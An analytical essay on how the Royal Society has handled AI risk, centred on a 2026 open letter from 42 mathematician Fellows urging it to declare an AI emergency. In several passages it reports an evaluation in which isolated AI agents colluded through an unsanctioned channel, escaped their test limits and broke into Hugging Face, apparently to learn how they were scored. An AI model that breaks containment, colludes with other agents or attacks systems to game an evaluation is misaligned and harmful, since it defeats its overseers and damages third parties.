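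Legitimacy is another reason to stress near-term questions. Ordinary people can judge whether an employer should use a certain tool, and in the Society's dialogue they did so with some care. But very few people can check a claim about the dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model, so debate about frontier risk tends to depend on the companies and a small group of specialists. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks, and warned that a few companies could capture their regulators. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), of Oxford, make a related complaint in *AI's existential crisis*. They argue that while AI companies warn of existential risk from their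 own products, the public that funds and fuels the technology should demand more than promises of growth.

This is a good argument for dealing with present harms but a weaker one for leaving frontier risks until later, because a government can do both and the remedies for present harms would not necessarily prevent a disaster.

### What the Society's horizon missed

The Society's planning horizon ran to 2027, long enough to include the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the Society misjudged what would happen in that time. Much of its reasoning about governance depended on AI remaining a collection of narrow systems. It argued that machine learning algorithms were "just computer programs", with so many uses that governing them all would be "odd, unwieldy, and intrusive". In its view, transport regulators could oversee driverless cars and medical regulators diagnosis.

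That reasoning works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no particular sector until someone uses it and may then be used in all of them. It fails altogether when harm occurs before any customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. No sector regulator was supervising the test, and rules that apply at the point of use would not have covered it.

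The House of Commons science committee soon asked the government for an update on the agents' escape from their test limits, in a letter dated 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026), by then a more senior minister for AI, told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the business committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

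Hardly anybody in 2017 predicted all this, so a report from that year can't fairly be blamed for missing it. But by late 2023, general-purpose models were in wide use and the government had organised a summit on them, so ignorance of the technology can't explain why the Society chose to study disinformation and scientific practice at that point.

### Do the two agendas share remedies?

A defender of the Society could reasonably reply that the choice of focus matters less than it seems, because the same tools serve both agendas. The 2017 research list included interpretability, verification and robustness, which safety researchers working on frontier models also want. The report also raised the idea of a system that monitors its own actions and raises an alert when conditions differ from those of its training. Filling four of the committee's ten gaps, those in independent verification, incident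 reporting, liability and whistleblower protection, would help a person wrongly refused a loan as well as a country facing a cyber-attack. The committee also includes digital rights among its five approaches.

The overlap is smaller in the details. "Evaluation" can mean forty students checking a released model for falsehoods, or specialists testing whether an unreleased one can break out of its computer. The second kind needs legal access, secure facilities and staff whom companies are competing to hire. Unlike the first kind, it can also become the starting point of a break-in, as it did in the July incident.

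The two agendas can conflict over openness. The Society favours open models and data in research so that other scientists can check the results, and anyone could download Llama 2, the model its students tested. The Commons committee treats the release of such models as a special danger because developers can't recall them. Someone has to decide which concern takes priority for a given model, and calling both of them transparency doesn't settle that.

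Other frontier remedies have no near-term counterpart in the Society's work. A power to halt deployment, or a rule on how a company contains an unreleased model, would be excessive for a shopping recommender. If the worry about control is justified, these remedies may matter most, and a programme built around present social questions is unlikely to produce them by itself.

### Fellows who warn of extinction

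Some of the Society's Fellows have given much stronger warnings about AI than the Society has. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In May that year he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Yoshua Bengio, another Fellow, also signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, who had served on the Society's 2017 working group. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

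The Society need not share their view. Fellows are elected for their scientific work, which does not guarantee that they forecast well, and other specialists think extinction very unlikely. Hinton's percentage is a personal judgement, not an experimental result. If the Society adopted its most famous members' opinion on a disputed question, it would abandon the method that gives its advice any special value. But it could take the warnings seriously by using that same method to gather the evidence on loss of control, set out where specialists disagree and why, and say which findings ought to change a minister's mind, without endorsing Hinton's percentage.

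## What happened when Fellows asked it to declare an AI emergency?

Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote an open letter to its President, Sir Paul Nurse, on 16 September 2026. They asked the Society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency. The Society was used to giving ministers evidence and convening people who disagreed, but the mathematicians were asking it to take a side publicly and quickly.

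A public argument about whether AI could cause human extinction was already under way. Ball's Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces it to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

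Many people suspected that such warnings were hype from the companies. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green addressed that suspicion when he announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a guest post on the blog of the mathematician Terence Tao. He argued that mathematicians could see for themselves how fast AI was developing, perhaps better than other scientists could, and that they should be very worried.

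### What the mathematicians saw, and what they inferred

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots in a pattern can be exactly the same distance apart. Erdős thought a regular grid was about the best arrangement, but the model found less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs. On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, three of them also from Erdős, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). A result followed on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

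The signatories wrote that the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone in three months from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions (quoted in Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*).

The rest of their reasoning comes second-hand from *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a British news report. It reports that the signatories thought the models already matched leading mathematicians in many areas and would probably surpass them fairly soon. They reasoned that if AI could improve this quickly in mathematics, it might do the same in cyber-attacks, the control of autonomous weapons, the design of biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They concluded that warnings of danger deserved to be taken seriously, and that it would be too late by the time the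 danger was obvious to everyone.

The part of this argument about mathematics has held up well. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, listed two versions of the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems people had resolved with substantial help from AI.

The inference from mathematical ability to danger is weaker. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which gives a model a clear standard to train against. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to work with laboratories and living material, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. A system can also be very capable and still be under control. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about cyber-attacks than any mathematical result. The mathematicians could vouch that the companies weren't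 exaggerating how fast their models were improving, which answered the charge of hype, at least in their own field.

### What they asked for, and who could sign

The signatories asked the Society to acknowledge publicly that the situation was an emergency and to use its authority to convey this to the government and the media. They did not propose a plan for regulation or a moratorium on large models. This probably made the letter easier to sign, since people who disagree about remedies can still agree that a problem is urgent. It also left open what ministers should do after a declaration.

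The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." This rule, which the Society did not have for its 2017 working group, made it hard to dismiss the letter as marketing. But it also meant that Tao, a Fellow who supported the letter, could not be one of the 42 signatories because he had collaborated with the AI industry. People with that kind of experience often know the models best.

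Other mathematicians dealt with AI companies while staying independent of them. When OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, they agreed with the company to set up their own group instead. The nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) are unpaid and will advise any AI company whose models matter to mathematics. Their first question was how OpenAI should release a large number of results from an internal model.

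The letter quickly gained support. A second document, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), invited mathematicians outside the Society to add their names, and the total reached almost 200 within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Luckhurst reports that another 500 mathematicians had endorsed it by mid-November. That is a lot of support for a single discipline, although an open sign-up form can't show how many mathematicians read the letter and chose not to sign.

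### The Society's response

Neither Nurse nor the Society appears to have replied publicly to the letter. The Society did host a one-day meeting, Mathematics in the age of AI, at its London headquarters on 29 October. Green organised it with Jon Keating, also of Oxford. About 300 people attended, with standing room only, and at least 700 more watched online.

It is not entirely clear whether the meeting was a response to the letter. Green had announced the letter and helped to organise the meeting, which took place only six weeks later. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green and Keating convened it for a broader reason, in response to recent events in mathematics. Luckhurst treats the meeting as the Society's response but doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind. Most likely the same events prompted both, and hosting the meeting was the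 closest the Society came to answering the letter.

The meeting was mainly about the future of mathematics. Green opened it by saying there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat". The Society published a summary note on 16 November, and its introduction to the note appears in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on an American blog unconnected to Downing Street. The introduction lists the subjects speakers considered: the use of AI to discover and verify proofs, the importance of human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture, and the prospects of early-career researchers. It does not mention danger to humanity. One of the thousand or so attendees may well have raised it, but the Society did not present it as a theme of the day.

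This agenda was closer to a different statement from the same month. Days before the Fellows wrote to Nurse, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their subject (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Scientific American). The October meeting took up the medallists' worry about harm to mathematics, whereas the 42 had written about "humanity and civilisation".

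The Society says its note reflects "the range of views expressed". A meeting at Harvard the week before had been more definite. There, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry spent two days in working groups and agreed on seven main recommendations. One of them, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), is for lasting partnerships to advance discovery, human understanding "and AI safety". Thirty-two invited people can agree much more easily than a packed lecture hall, and even they mentioned safety only briefly. Still, the Society could have asked a smaller group to draft a position on the letter's central claim, and there is no sign that it did.

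### Should an academy declare an emergency?

The case for a declaration starts with the Society's authority. Ministers and editors hear warnings about AI from companies, campaigners and former employees, and can suspect them all of having an agenda. A national academy is harder to dismiss, especially when the Fellows urging it to act have no significant ties to the industry. A declaration would also be quicker than a report. The Society took about two years to produce its 2017 report on machine learning, whereas the signatories had watched models progress from the level of a student to that of a researcher in three months. A careful report that began in September 2026 and took as long would describe systems no longer in use.

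The 42 signatories were a little over 2% of the Society's roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, so opponents can point out that they do not speak for the Fellowship. That figure understates their support, because the letter was only for mathematicians without significant industry ties. But nobody knows what the biologists, chemists and engineers think, and a declaration would commit them too. Even mathematicians differed over collective statements that month. Gowers (2026) published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* the day after the Fellows' letter appeared.

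A more serious objection is that being good at mathematics doesn't make someone good at forecasting risk. Ball similarly argues that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they built AI, and that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Only part of this criticism applies to the Fellows' letter, since its signatories don't build AI and were reporting on work they are qualified to judge. The objection is stronger where the letter moves from theorems to weapons and pathogens. The Society has Fellows who know a great deal about pathogens, and its own standard for evidence synthesis would require it to ask them before declaring anything.

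A declaration seems to pose little risk to the Society's access to ministers in this case. The worry is that ministers listen to the Society because it does not campaign, and that one dramatic statement could use up trust that took decades to build. But twelve days after the letter, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan was calling on countries to "harden and build defenses" against AI risks, as Ahmed (2026) reported for Fortune in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. A minister who says this is unlikely to stop listening to an academy that agrees with him. His remarks also weaken the case for a declaration, because he evidently did not need one to take the subject seriously and might have had more use for advice on which defences to build.

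### Climate change and European research funding

The Society has advocated on other subjects, which weakens the defence that it stayed silent here because it does not advocate. In June 2005 it joined the academies of the other G8 countries, Brazil, China and India in calling on governments to take prompt action to reduce the causes of climate change. The following year it put public pressure on ExxonMobil, when one of its officials wrote to the company's British arm asking it to stop funding groups that, in the Society's view, misrepresented climate science.

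The Society also pressed ministers for years to take the UK into Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme, after Brexit left British scientists' place in it uncertain. The UK joined in January 2024. There is little sign that the campaign damaged relations with the government, which paid for the Society's new fellowship scheme two months later. Perhaps ministers expect a scientific academy to ask for research money and don't resent it.

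So the Society does advocate, and its restraint on AI is a choice, which it can defend on the evidence. By 2005 climate scientists had decades of measurements and three major international assessments, and the Society knew more about Horizon Europe than almost anyone. There is no comparable body of agreed findings on whether people will lose control of AI. The signatories answered that such agreement might come too late.

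Fellows had also challenged the Society in 2010, when 43 of them complained that its public statements on climate change made the science sound more certain than it was. The Society responded with a new guide that separated what scientists widely agreed on from what they still debated and what they did not understand well. A similar guide would have been a suitable response to the mathematicians' 2026 letter, although they wanted more alarm rather than more caution.

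### The US National Academies

The American academies faced the same headlines in September and did not declare an emergency either. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), a feature they published on 24 September, lists their recent work: expert discussions of the responsible use of AI in research, reports on the future of work and on biotechnology, and a "rapid expert consultation" on cybersecurity. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the academies were looking for ways to explore how people could pursue AI "safely and for the benefit of all".

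This response was mild, and much of it listed finished work. But the Americans at least addressed the public worry about safety directly, eight days after the Fellows' letter, and could cite studies of two of the dangers that troubled the mathematicians, biological misuse and cyber-attacks. The rapid consultation is the most useful precedent for the Royal Society, because it lets an academy give expert advice on one urgent part of the problem without spending two years on a report or asking all its members to endorse a forecast of extinction.
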